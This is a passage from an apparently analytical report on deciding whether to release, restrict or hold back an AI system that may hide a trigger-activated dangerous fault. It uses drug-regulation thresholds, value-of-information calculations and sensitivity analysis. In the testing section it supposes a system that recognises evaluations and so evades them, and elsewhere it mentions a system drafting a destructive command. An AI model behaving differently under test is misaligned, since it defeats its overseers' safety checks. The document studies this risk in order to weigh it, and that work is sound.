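The sum is valid only if the decision maker cares about the chances for each attribute separately, not about how the attributes vary together. For example, a fault might cut the power at two hospitals. In the first gamble, either both hospitals lose power or neither does, with equal probability. In the second, exactly one loses power, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each hospital has a 50% chance of losing power in either gamble, so the sum is the same for both. Most people would prefer the second gamble,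 because patients can move to the hospital that still has power.

Keeney and Raiffa's weaker condition, utility independence, allows for this. It requires only that preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. For two attributes, the formula gains an extra term:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If keeping only one hospital powered has a utility of 0.8, both weights are 0.8 and the extra term has a coefficient of −0.6. Losing exactly one hospital then has a utility of 0.8, while a 50-50 gamble between losing both and losing neither has an expected utility of only 0.5. A developer that used the simple sum would see no special harm in a fault that disables both hospitals at once.

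Fenton and Neil use a different kind of weighted sum for their nuclear regulator. A Bayesian network predicts how each option will perform on the uncertain criteria, such as safety, and the analyst multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and adds the results. An expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability, whereas a sum of criteria may treat the probability of harm as a score, so its influence depends on how the analyst scales it.

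Analysts often scale a criterion by giving the worst option 0 and the best 1. Suppose the developer scores benefit and safety this way, with equal weights, and then adds a reckless fourth option, full release without monitoring, which has a 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 chance of uncontained harm.

| Option | Benefit score | Safety score, three options | Total | Safety score, four options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
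| Full release | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Restricted release | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Holding back | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full release, no monitoring | 1 | | | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding the reckless option moves full release from joint last to first, although nobody would choose the reckless option and no judgement about harm has changed. It also makes the range of safety five times as wide, so the weight on safety should have grown fivefold relative to the weight on benefit. Keeney and Raiffa avoid the problem by asking how much a move from the worst level to the best is worth on each attribute, which ties the weight to the range. With safety weighted 5 to 1 against benefit, restricted release is ahead again. A weighted sum can match an expected utility only if its weights come from trade-offs like these.

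### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections of drugs

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or by rejecting one that works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a trial to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected harm to patients from both errors.

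The working paper that preceded the article, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the model. The drug has an even chance of being effective, and a trial enrols n patients in each of two arms. If N people have the disease, the expected cost is:

½ × (N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½ × (N·c₂·β + n·γ·N·c₂)

Here α is the chance of approving an ineffective drug, and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. The harm per patient is c₁ for the first error and c₂ for the second. The terms with n cover harm during the trial to patients who take an ineffective drug and to everyone who waits longer for an effective one because the trial is larger.

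Both costs come from US data on the burden of disease. For a wrong rejection, the cost is the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

Years lived with disability carry weights between 0 and 1, such as 0.005 for mild anaemia and 0.519 for terminal cancer without medication. Applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment gives a loss of 0.07 for a wrong approval.

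| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 |

The published article gives threshold ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. With an even prior, a threshold of 27.9% would mean that about 22% of approved pancreatic cancer drugs did not work. This is tolerable in the model because wrongly rejecting such a drug does ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one.

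Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards to find the values that would make the usual practice optimal. A conventional trial with a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be optimal for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and 17,510 patients. None of the 25 leading causes of death they studied is that mild. A regulator could apply the same method to its past release decisions to find the values those decisions imply.

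The exact thresholds are less reliable than the pattern. The paper sets the harm of a wrong rejection equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if an effective drug would remove all of it, but the trial is designed to detect a modest effect of an eighth of a standard deviation. Under the paper's formulas, the threshold for a pancreatic cancer drug that relieved a tenth of the burden would be about 3.6%. Raising the prior probability that the drug works from 50% to 60% raises the pancreatic threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%, mostly because a smaller trial then becomes optimal.

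### Whose benefits and harms count

Burden-of-disease data describe patients in general, but the patients themselves may weigh benefits and risks differently. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks, and derived a utility for each feature from their choices. An effective device would add a year of life with marked physical limitation, but would raise deaths within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and complications by 10 points.

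The best threshold for that device was 3.2%, close to the standard threshold. For the more risk-tolerant patients, many of whom already had a cardiac device, it was 9.4%. The risk-averse patients would be worse off even if the device worked, so under their utilities the regulator should reject it without a trial. The average of 3.2% fits neither group well. Device manufacturers and the FDA contributed funding and employed some of the researchers.

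The average was also sensitive to the size of the benefit, because by the patients' figures the device's risks offset about 78% of the value of the extra year. With a gain of 0.8 years instead of one, the threshold drops to 0.4%, and with 0.7 years the device is not worth having. Whenever a benefit and a harm nearly cancel, small errors in either utility have large effects on the decision.

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) says the agency may refuse a drug that does more harm than good across the intended population, even if some patients would accept the risk. The agency is more likely to approve a drug if doctors can identify the patients who stand to benefit most, and the same reasoning applies to a restricted release of an advanced system. The FDA also counts some harms to people other than the patient, including the spread of infectious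 disease and the misuse of opioids by others who get hold of them.

Harm to outsiders is a larger problem with AI. The experts in the MIT study considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. If the developer in the example has total assets worth 500 on its utility scale, it can't lose more than that, however much harm its system does. If it weighed only its own losses against the same benefit of 10, it would accept a 1 in 50 chance of uncontained harm, ten times the chance it would accept if it also counted harm to others.

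Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patient representatives, perhaps with doctors, companies and others, should estimate how much harm each kind of error does, while officials keep the final decision. A board for AI releases would also need members who aren't customers, because an AI incident may harm bystanders who got no benefit from the system and had no say in its release. Patients, by contrast, usually get the benefits as well as the side effects of a drug they agree to take.

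### Deaths and lasting losses

Valuing a death at $10 million means that people would pay about $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, not that anyone would accept $10 million to die. The figure is reasonable for small risks spread over many people, but it is of little use for valuing a disaster that kills a large part of a community, where the survivors also lose the institutions they depend on.

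Analysts who refuse to use money still have to compare deaths with lesser harms. The severity formula for drugs counts a death as much as one year lived with a complete loss of health, so two hundred people with mild anaemia for a year count as much as one death at any age. Few people would defend that equivalence if asked directly.

The 5,000 in the example must also include losses that continue after the year ends. Suppose the harm causes a loss of 250 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the present value of that loss is 250/0.05 = 5,000, but at 1% it is 25,000. Lowering the rate from 5% to 1% therefore lowers the acceptable chance of harm from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,500. Someone who would not accept any chance of a permanent loss, whatever the benefit, cannot assign it a finite utility and needs a risk limit instead.

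### Delay and harm that would happen anyway

Holding a system back also harms people, but they are harder to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that the FDA is too cautious because newspapers report the deaths a bad drug causes, while nobody can name the people who died waiting for a good one. This plausibly explains a regulator's incentives, but it doesn't establish how large the loss from delay is. An AI developer usually has the opposite incentive, because it earns money only from what it releases.

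In the drug model, each additional patient per arm adds a loss equal to 0.004% of the loss from never approving an effective drug. A trial with 1,000 patients per arm therefore loses 4% of the drug's value to delay. In the AI example, the gap between a utility of 0 for holding back and 10 for release already represents the loss from holding back. Changing the utility of holding back to −10 while keeping release at 10 would count that loss twice.

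A developer may argue that a rival's system would cause the same harm anyway. If there is an even chance of this, the developer might count only half of the 5,000, or 2,500. But the rival might also serve the same customers. If they would get half the benefit from the rival, release adds only 5, and the ratio is 500 to 1 again. The FDA adjusts benefits similarly when it tolerates less risk from a drug because safer treatments already exist.

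Whether harm would happen anyway depends on its cause. An attacker who would use whichever system is available may do the same damage whether or not the developer releases, while a fault in the developer's own system is an additional source of accidents. How much harm to count also depends on who is deciding. If two developers are each sure that the other will release, each may put its own contribution at zero, and neither counts harm that they could have prevented together. A regulator with authority over both should count that harm in full.

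### Why regulators mostly leave the numbers out

The FDA describes its own framework as a "structured, qualitative approach". Reviewers fill in a table with rows for the condition, the current treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. For each row, they record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall judgement. The table does not require them to assign utilities or use a formula to combine the rows.

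This lets reviewers respond to unusual features of a case and doesn't require preference data, which often do not exist. But two reviewers may agree on every row and still reach opposite conclusions, and the table doesn't show how much weight each gave to side effects. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease despite disputes over its effectiveness, when patients had few alternatives. Montazerhodjat and Lo would allow a threshold of about 5% for that disease, twice the standard one. The FDA may have made a similar allowance for severity, but it gave no number that a critic could compare with the 5%.

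Draft FDA guidance on Bayesian methods from January 2026 would let a company and the agency set a trial's success criteria by minimising the expected loss from wrong approvals and wrong rejections, with safety included in the loss. The draft doesn't explain how to put values on these losses. A statisticians' blog post, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), supports the idea but criticises the passage as highly generic and only a paragraph long.

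Chaudhuri and colleagues favour introducing such values cautiously. The company would design its trial to the usual 2.5% standard, and the regulator would then consider the threshold based on patients' utilities as one input among several. The trial would still be valid if the regulator rejected the utilities.

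## Comparing release, restriction, delay and further testing

The developer now has a probability and a utility for every outcome, so it can calculate which option is best. To solve an influence diagram, an analyst starts with the last decision and works backwards to the first. At each decision, the analyst averages each option's utility over whatever the decision maker will not know when choosing, then picks the option with the highest average. The analyst has to work backwards because the value of an early step, such as a test, depends on what the developer will do with the result. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes the same procedure for security decisions.

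### The choice without further testing

With only one decision to make, the developer subtracts each option's expected losses from its benefit:

EU(full release) = 10 − 0.008 × 50 − 0.002 × 5,000 = −0.4

EU(restricted release) = 4 − 0.0016 × 50 − 0.0004 × 5,000 = 1.92

Holding the system back has a utility of 0, so restricted release is best. If one unit of utility is worth $10 million, as in the conversion to lives, restricted release is worth about $19 million a year more than holding back.

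A test would change only the probability of the fault, so it helps to write the same sums in terms of that probability, p. When a faulty system meets its trigger, the average loss is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,040. The chance of a trigger is 0.5 under full release and 0.1 under restricted release, which gives:

EU(full release) = 10 − 520p

EU(restricted release) = 4 − 104p

### What a test is worth

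Suppose the developer can run a test that recreates the unusual situations in which the fault would act. The test catches the fault in 80% of faulty systems and raises a false alarm in 5% of fault-free ones. The chance of a pass is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.935, and the probability of the fault after a pass is 0.004/0.935 = 0.0043. The table compares this test with a weaker one that catches 20% of faults and has the same false alarm rate.

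| Evidence | Chance of this result | Probability of the fault | Full release | Restricted release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | | 0.0200 | −0.40 | 1.92 | restricted release |
| 80% test, pass | 0.935 | 0.0043 | 7.78 | 3.56 | full release |
| 80% test, alarm | 0.065 | 0.2462 | −118.00 | −21.60 | holding back |
| 20% test, pass | 0.947 | 0.0169 | 1.21 | 2.24 | restricted release |
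| 20% test, alarm | 0.053 | 0.0755 | −29.25 | −3.85 | holding back |

With the 80% test, the developer should release in full after a pass and hold back after an alarm. Three in four alarms are false, but a 25% chance of the fault is far too high for any release. This plan has an expected utility of 0.935 × 7.78 + 0.065 × 0 = 7.27, compared with 1.92 without the test. The information is therefore worth 5.35 before subtracting the cost of the test.

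Under this plan, the chance of uncontained harm is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0004. This is the same as for restricted release without a test, but the plan's expected utility is almost four times as high.

If an investigation could show for certain whether the fault exists, the developer would release in full 98% of the time and hold back otherwise. The expected utility would be 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so perfect information about the fault is worth 9.8 − 1.92 = 7.88. No investigation of the fault can be worth more than this in the model, so a developer can reject a more expensive one without working out how accurate it is.

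A test that catches 20% of faults is worth only 0.20, about a twenty-sixth as much as one that catches 80%. After a pass, the developer still chooses restricted release, as it would have without the test, so the whole gain comes from holding the system back after an alarm. A pass would justify full release only if the test caught at least about a third of faults.

A thousand ordinary trials are worth nothing here, however clean the record, because they leave the probability of the fault at 0.02.

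Trusting a weak test too much can be worse than having no test. Suppose the developer believes its test catches 80% of faults, but the system recognises most tests and the true figure is 20%. The developer will release in full after a pass, for an expected utility of 0.947 × 10 − 0.016 × 520 = 1.15, less than the 1.92 from restricted release without testing.

Testing also takes time. If the 80% test takes three months, and triggers are equally likely throughout the year, holding the system back during the test and then following the result is worth about 5.3 for the year. Running a restricted release during the test raises this to about 5.8. Even if the test took eight months and the system were held back throughout, testing would be worth slightly more than a year of restricted release with no test.

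### Restricted release as a source of information

A restricted release also tests the system, since customers may trigger the fault. In the example it is a poor test because a faulty system has only a 0.1 chance of meeting its trigger within a year, so a clean year lowers the probability of the fault only from 0.02 to 0.018. It would take four clean years for full release to look better than restricted release for the following year. The test also reveals the fault only through a real incident, and monitoring misses one in five of these.

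The developer could learn more by looking for harmless signs of the fault, such as a destructive command the system drafts and then abandons. If reviewing the logs during restricted release revealed the fault as reliably as the 80% test, the second year would be worth at least 7.27 instead of about 2. How much the developer learns from a restricted release therefore depends more on what it records than on how long the release lasts.

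Learning from customers can change the ranking of the options when the developer plans over a longer period. For example, a developer planning for two years could hold the system back in the second year if an incident reveals the fault, and otherwise choose the best option given what it has learned.

| First-year choice | Value in first year | Two-year total if incidents come to light at once | Two-year total if they stay hidden until the end |
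|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −0.40 | 4.30 | 1.52 |
| Restricted release | 1.92 | 4.04 | 3.84 |
| Holding back | 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |

If incidents are detected immediately, full release goes from the lowest-ranked option to the highest. It exposes a fault five times as fast, and a year without incidents cuts the probability of the fault to about 0.01, low enough to make a second year of full release attractive. But getting this information would expose the public to a 1 in 500 chance of uncontained harm. Running the 80% test first is worth about 15.6 over the same two years, so full release is a bad way to learn about the fault if a decent test is available.

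Full release loses its advantage if the damage stays hidden, for example if a system corrupts backups that nobody opens for a year. The developer then starts the second year knowing no more than it did a year earlier, and restricted release has a much higher expected utility.

Deployment evidence can also come too late for other reasons, or be impossible to act on. If the first incident is uncontained, withdrawing the system afterwards prevents only further incidents. A developer that replaces its system every few months may have little evidence about one version before it releases the next. If customers have downloaded the system and can run it themselves, the developer may learn of a fault in time but be unable to withdraw the system.

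Restricted release can also give others time to prepare, which matters when attackers and defenders would both use the new system, for example to find weaknesses in software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a period before public release in which the developer restricts access so that protection can improve. The developer chooses the length of this period by weighing the gain in protection against the losses from delay. In such a model, restricted release can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing about its own system, as long as defenders use the time to repair their software.

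### Waiting before an irreversible step

An irreversible step needs a stronger case than a reversible one. Suppose other evidence has halved the probability of the fault to 0.01, and an inspection method available in a year will show whether the fault exists. Full release is then worth 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 a year, more than restricted release, so a developer that looked only one year ahead would choose it.

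Over two years, the answer depends on whether the developer can withdraw the system:

- If full release means letting customers download the system, it is worth 2 × 4.8 = 9.6, because the developer can't act on the result of the inspection.
- Waiting a year and releasing only if the inspection finds no fault is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.
- If the system runs on the developer's own servers, releasing it now and withdrawing it if the inspection finds the fault is worth 4.8 + 9.9 = 14.7.

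Waiting is therefore better than an irreversible release, even though it gives up a year with an expected utility of 4.8. The comparison overstates the value of the download option, since it assumes the developer's monitoring would work as well on copies that customers run themselves.

Without the inspection, waiting would be worth 4.8, the value of release in the second year. Economists call the difference of 5.1 a quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping an option open because information will arrive before the decision. A developer or regulator that proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, and when. In the original example, a year of holding the system back with nothing to learn is worth 1.92 less than a year of restricted release.

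The risk of permanent harm strengthens the case for waiting because later information can't reverse such harm, whereas a year's delay may only postpone the benefits. But delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the deaths of patients the system would have helped treat.

### Solving larger models

The example is small enough to solve by hand, but the number of possible plans grows quickly. If the developer sees ten yes-or-no results before choosing among three options, there are 1,024 combinations of results and 3¹⁰²⁴ plans, a number with 489 digits. The developer can avoid listing them by working backwards and finding the best option for each combination separately.

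*Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (2023) describes two established ways to solve an influence diagram. An analyst can convert the diagram into a decision tree and solve it by working backwards from the end, or remove the nodes one by one, averaging over the uncertain ones and maximising over the decisions. Both methods usually assume that the decision maker remembers every earlier choice and observation.

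Ordinary influence diagrams assume that whoever makes a decision knows all the earlier decisions and the information behind them. Large organisations often don't meet this assumption. The people who decide on a release may see only a one-page summary of tests that another team chose and ran. A limited memory influence diagram can represent this situation, but it is harder to solve because one team's best choice may depend on what the other does. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for diagrams with simple structures and few states per variable, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their exact algorithm still handled random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible solutions.

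Release models often mix discrete variables, such as whether a fault exists, with continuous ones, such as the size of a loss. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, review the main methods for continuous variables:

- Gaussian influence diagrams use bell curves. One well-known version assumes that decisions don't affect the continuous variables' distributions, which rules out a restriction that reduces losses.
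- Mixtures of truncated exponentials replace a curve with pieces that the software can integrate exactly.
- Monte Carlo methods draw many random cases and average the results.
- Discretisation, the standard approach, cuts each continuous variable into intervals.

Another method, augmented probability simulation, treats the decision as a random variable. It draws decisions and outcomes together, in proportion to probability times utility, so it draws the decisions with the highest expected utility most often. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) uses this method to solve diagrams with two opposing agents and variables that may be continuous.

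Discretisation needs care when rare losses dominate the decision. A single interval for all losses above 1,000 would treat 5,000 and 50,000 as the same outcome. Using more intervals reduces this error but makes the model larger. Terho and colleagues warn that the limits of existing solvers may force analysts to use coarser intervals than they would like.

The new method turns the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each possible choice becomes a variable equal to 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not. The test case was the inspection and maintenance of a turbine, with nine uncertain variables and two decisions. With six intervals per variable, this problem has about 90 million combinations of states and choices. The new method solved all 50 random versions, averaging about five minutes with adjusted solver settings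 and 19 minutes with the default ones. The best earlier method of the same kind ran out of memory with five intervals per variable.

The new method could handle a choice among seven geological tests in an oil-drilling problem, but with eight it ran out of the 16 gigabytes of memory available. The main experiments compare it only with other mixed-integer methods, so they don't show that it beats every older algorithm. Six intervals are also few for a loss that may vary by a factor of a thousand.

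These programs can usefully optimise measures other than expected utility, such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average result across a chosen percentage of the worst cases. For the worst 1% of cases, it is −1,030 for full release, −204 for restricted release, −206 for the plan with the 80% test and 0 for holding back. A developer that looked only at this figure would not release. The programs can also cap the probability of a bad outcome and find the best plan within that limit.

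### When to stop testing software

The developer in the example can run its test once, but software companies usually test for weeks or months and have to decide when to stop. Many models of this problem weigh the cost of testing against the cost of faults that customers find. Ruggeri and Soyer (2017), in *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing*, review several of them. One gives the expected cost of releasing at time t as:

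cost(t) = c₁t + c₂m(t) + c₃[m(T) − m(t)]

Here m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, and T is the end of the product's life. Testing costs c₁ per day, repairing a fault costs c₂ before release, and repairing one afterwards costs c₃, which is larger. If testing finds faults more and more slowly, the cost is lowest when the number found per day has fallen to:

c₁ / (c₃ − c₂)

If testing costs $2,000 a day and repairing a fault costs $1,000 before release or $5,000 after it, a company should stop testing when it finds fewer than one fault every two days.

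The formula uses one average cost for every fault, which is a serious weakness when a few faults could be disastrous. If one remaining fault in 50 would cost $50 million, the average cost after release is about $1 million. The company should then keep testing until it finds fewer than one fault in about 500 days. Even this rule assumes that testing finds disastrous faults as quickly as others, but the faults that survive a long test tend to be those that rarely show. Some of the models that Ruggeri and Soyer review add a penalty for failure after release or set a minimum reliability for the software.

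The company can also decide stage by stage. After each stage of testing it updates its beliefs and compares the expected loss from releasing now with the expected loss from testing once more and then deciding again:

L*ᵢ = min{ expected loss from release after stage i, expected loss from stage i + 1 + L*ᵢ₊₁ }

L*ᵢ is the lowest expected loss the company can achieve from stage i onwards, given the results so far. Finding it requires working backwards through every possible sequence of results. Because this is difficult, one proposal is to look only one stage ahead and stop testing if one more test isn't worth its cost.

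Looking only one stage ahead can end testing too early. Suppose the developer in the example can repeat the 80% test with fresh scenarios, and the runs are independent once we know whether the fault is present. The first run is worth 5.35. After a pass, a second run is worth 1.25. After two passes, a third run is worth nothing, because the developer would release in full even if it raised an alarm.

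After two passes, a third run, followed by a fourth if the third raises an alarm, is worth 0.27, because two alarms would lead the developer to hold back. The developer should continue testing if each run costs less than about 0.25, although looking only one run ahead would lead it to stop. If repeated runs all miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms, runs after the first have no value.

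### Release with competitors

A company that keeps testing may lose customers to a rival. Zeephongsekul and Chiera, in a 1995 paper that Ruggeri and Soyer discuss, model two producers competing for a single sale. Each producer's chance of selling rises at first as its software becomes more reliable, then falls as the software becomes obsolete. If producer 1 releases at time x, after its rival has released at time y, its expected profit is:

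p₁ × (1 − A₂(y)) × A₁(x) − cost₁(x)

Here p₁ is producer 1's price, A₁(x) is its chance of a sale without the rival, and A₂(y) is the chance that the rival has already taken the customer. Suppose further testing would raise A₁(x) from 0.5 to 0.7, but would let the rival release first with a 0.4 chance of taking the customer. Producer 1's overall chance of a sale then falls from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the extra testing reduces its expected sales.

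The game's solution assumes that each producer knows the other's chances of a sale, an assumption that Ruggeri and Soyer call sometimes unrealistic. Adversarial risk analysis drops it and is used to advise only one side. Banks, Gallego and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain that the analyst sets out the opponent's decision problem and puts probability distributions on everything unknown in it, such as the opponent's utilities and capabilities. The analyst can then draw values for the unknowns, solve the opponent's problem, and repeat this many times. The results form a probability distribution over the opponent's actions, which the analyst adds to the advised company's influence diagram as an ordinary uncertain variable.

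Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support* (2025), apply this approach to a developer deciding when to release an AI system. Their framework models producers and buyers, and covers the developer's uncertainty about faults in its system, costs, and the presence of competitors. Arce, Das and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Supporting product launching decisions with adversarial risk analysis*, extend this work from one buyer to many and let the developer choose its price as well as its release time. Their numerical example, inspired by the earlier study, has one company competing with two rivals.

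In the numerical case, the company is risk-neutral, so its utility is its profit, which is sales revenue minus costs. As in the stopping problem, the costs are for testing, repairs before release and repairs after release.

The company models the expected number of faults found by time t as m(t) = atᶜ. It sets priors for a and c and updates them with the failure times from testing. The model assumes that repairs never introduce new faults and that faults appear in the same pattern before and after release. The second assumption is doubtful for an AI system whose customers use it in ways that testers did not anticipate.

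Buyers prefer software that is early, cheap and has few remaining faults. The company treats the weight they give to each as uncertain, and assumes that a better offer makes a purchase more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the simplest version, the rivals choose their release times and prices at random within ranges based on past behaviour. In a more strategic version, the more profit they expect from a choice, the more likely they are to make it.

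Arce and colleagues searched for the best release time on a scale from 0 to 2,000, using three methods for the simplest version.

| Rivals | Search method | Release time | Price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not strategic | Grid of possible choices | 283 | 8,333 | 2.84 million |
| Not strategic | Bayesian optimisation | 356 | 8,162 | 2.84 million |
| Not strategic | Simulated annealing | 759 | 7,711 | 2.78 million |
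| Strategic | Bayesian optimisation | 263 | 7,000 | 2.28 million |

With Bayesian optimisation, the release time falls from 356 to 263 when rivals are modelled as strategic. This is weak evidence that competition speeds up release, because different search methods give release times that differ by much more on the same problem. Releasing at 759 instead of 283 lowers profit by only about 2%, so many release times are nearly as good as the best. Competition has a clearer effect on profit, which falls by 20%.

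Competition can lead to more testing or less, depending on what rivals offer and what customers want. If one rival is likely to release cheap software early, the company does best to release as late as possible and compete on quality. If one rival is likely to release expensive, high-quality software late, a late release loses its advantage. When customers can buy from several companies instead of only one, the best release time drops to 101.

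As repairs after release become more expensive, the company also tests for longer, up to the last possible moment for release. But the model counts only costs that the company pays, so a developer using it for the dangerous fault would leave out most of the 5,000 units of harm unless the law made it pay for harm to others. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models how a policymaker might set this liability and the timing of access together. Depending on the circumstances, the best combination can lead to withholding the system, releasing it in stages or releasing it immediately. Full liability is not always best, because an attacker who expects defenders to repair their weaknesses has a reason to strike sooner.

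## Finding the inputs that change the decision

Restricted release is best with the developer's current estimates, but several of those estimates are little better than guesses. Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different inputs to find out which guesses affect the best option. A small change in a probability can change the best option even when a much larger one does not. Restricted release stays best when the probability of the fault rises from 0.02 to 0.035, which makes uncontained harm 75% more likely. But full release becomes best when the probability falls from 0.015 to 0.014, which makes that harm only 7% less likely.

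### Switching values

A switching value is the value of an input at which the best option changes. To find one, the developer sets the expected utilities of two options equal and solves for the input. With p as the probability of the fault, full and restricted release are equally good when:

10 − 520p = 4 − 104p, so p = 6/416 = 0.0144

Restricted release and holding back are equally good when 4 − 104p = 0, so p = 0.0385. Full release is therefore best when p is below 0.0144, restricted release when p is between 0.0144 and 0.0385, and holding back when p is above 0.0385.

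The same method works for utilities. If p stays at 0.02 and uncontained harm reduces utility by H, full release has an expected utility of 9.6 − 0.002H and restricted release has 3.92 − 0.0004H. The best option changes at H = 3,550 and again at H = 9,800. In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their current values.

| Input | Current value | Full release is best | Holding back is best |
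|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fault | 0.02 | below 0.0144 | above 0.0385 |
| Monitoring's failure rate, fault present | 0.2 | below 0.141 | above 0.394 |
| Monitoring's failure rate, fault absent | 0.01 | never | never |
| Chance of a trigger, full release | 0.5 | below 0.388 | never |
| Chance of a trigger, restricted release | 0.1 | never | above 0.192 |
| Cost of uncontained harm | 5,000 | below 3,550 | above 9,800 |
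| Cost of a contained incident | 50 | never | above 1,250 |
| Benefit of full release | 10 | above 12.3 | never |
| Benefit of restricted release | 4 | never | below 2.08 |

The developer can stop arguing about some of these inputs. The cost of a contained incident would have to be 25 times higher to change the decision, and the monitoring's failure rate in fault-free systems has no effect because those systems cause no incidents.

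The probability of the fault, the monitoring's failure rate in faulty systems and the cost of uncontained harm would each have to fall by a little under 30% to make full release best. They differ in how uncertain the developer is about them. The experts' highest estimate of the fault's probability is 16 times their lowest. The cost of harm ranges from 2,500, if a rival might cause the same harm anyway, to 25,000, if the harm is permanent and discounted at only 1%. Full release is best at 2,500, and holding back is best at 25,000. The disagreement over this cost is about values, so more testing would not settle it.

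Choosing the wrong option loses little utility when the input's true value is close to the switching value, because the two options are nearly equal there. If the true probability of the fault is 0.014, a developer that chooses restricted release loses only 0.18 in expected utility compared with full release. Losses are large when the input turns out to be far beyond the switching value.

### Running each expert separately

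The developer can run the model with each of the three experts' estimates of the fault probability, as well as with their averages.

| Source of the estimate | Probability of the fault | Full release | Restricted release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.005 | 7.40 | 3.48 | full release |
| Expert B | 0.02 | −0.40 | 1.92 | restricted release |
| Expert C | 0.08 | −31.60 | −4.32 | holding back |
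| Arithmetic mean | 0.035 | −8.20 | 0.36 | restricted release |
| Arithmetic mean without A | 0.05 | −16.00 | −1.20 | holding back |

Each expert's figure favours a different option. The geometric mean equals B's figure, so both ways of averaging favour restricted release. Without A's figure, both favour holding back. A works for the developer, so a regulator would want to know that the case for any release depends on A's estimate.

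The experts' estimates of how often the monitoring fails in faulty systems (0.05, 0.2 and 0.35) also affect the decision. If the developer uses the arithmetic mean of each input, restricted release is worth 0.36, but averaging the two inputs separately ignores the correlation between the experts' answers. If the developer instead runs each expert's pair of answers through the network and averages the three results, restricted release is worth −1.50 and holding back is best.

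### How the output depends on one entry

A larger network may have thousands of table entries. Software can still find the switching values quickly, because any posterior probability has a simple form as a function of one entry, x:

posterior = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

*Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) proves this result. The numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule are sums of products of table entries, and each product contains x at most once, so both are linear in x. At most three constants determine the curve, and software can find them by running the network for a few values of x. If the row containing x has more than two entries, the analyst rescales the others in proportion so that the row still adds to 1.

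When there is no evidence to condition on, the denominator is 1 and the curve is a straight line, so the developer could find its switching values by solving linear equations.

With evidence, the curve can be steep. Suppose the developer runs the test that catches 80% of faults and gets an alarm. If x is the test's false alarm rate, the probability of the fault is:

0.016 / (0.016 + 0.98x)

The probability that an alarm is correct is 62% at a false alarm rate of 1%, 25% at the assumed 5% and 14% at 10%, but the developer should hold the system back after an alarm in all three cases. Restricted release becomes the best response to an alarm only if the false alarm rate is above 41%.

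Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, found the same contrast in a network for judging the stage of a patient's oesophageal cancer. They measured the steepness of the curve at the current estimate (the sensitivity value) and how far an entry could move before a different stage became the most likely one (the admissible deviation).

| Patient | Current entry | Largest sensitivity value mentioned | Where the most likely stage changes |
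|---|---|---|---|
| Case 82 | 0.02 | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Case 120 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Case 63 | 0.05 | 1.34 | 0.048 |

An analyst who checked only the steepest curves would have examined the entry in case 82 and missed the one in case 120. Steepness can also change quickly along a curve. For another patient, the sensitivity value was 0.53 at the current entry of 0.07 but would have been 4.74 at an entry of 0.02.

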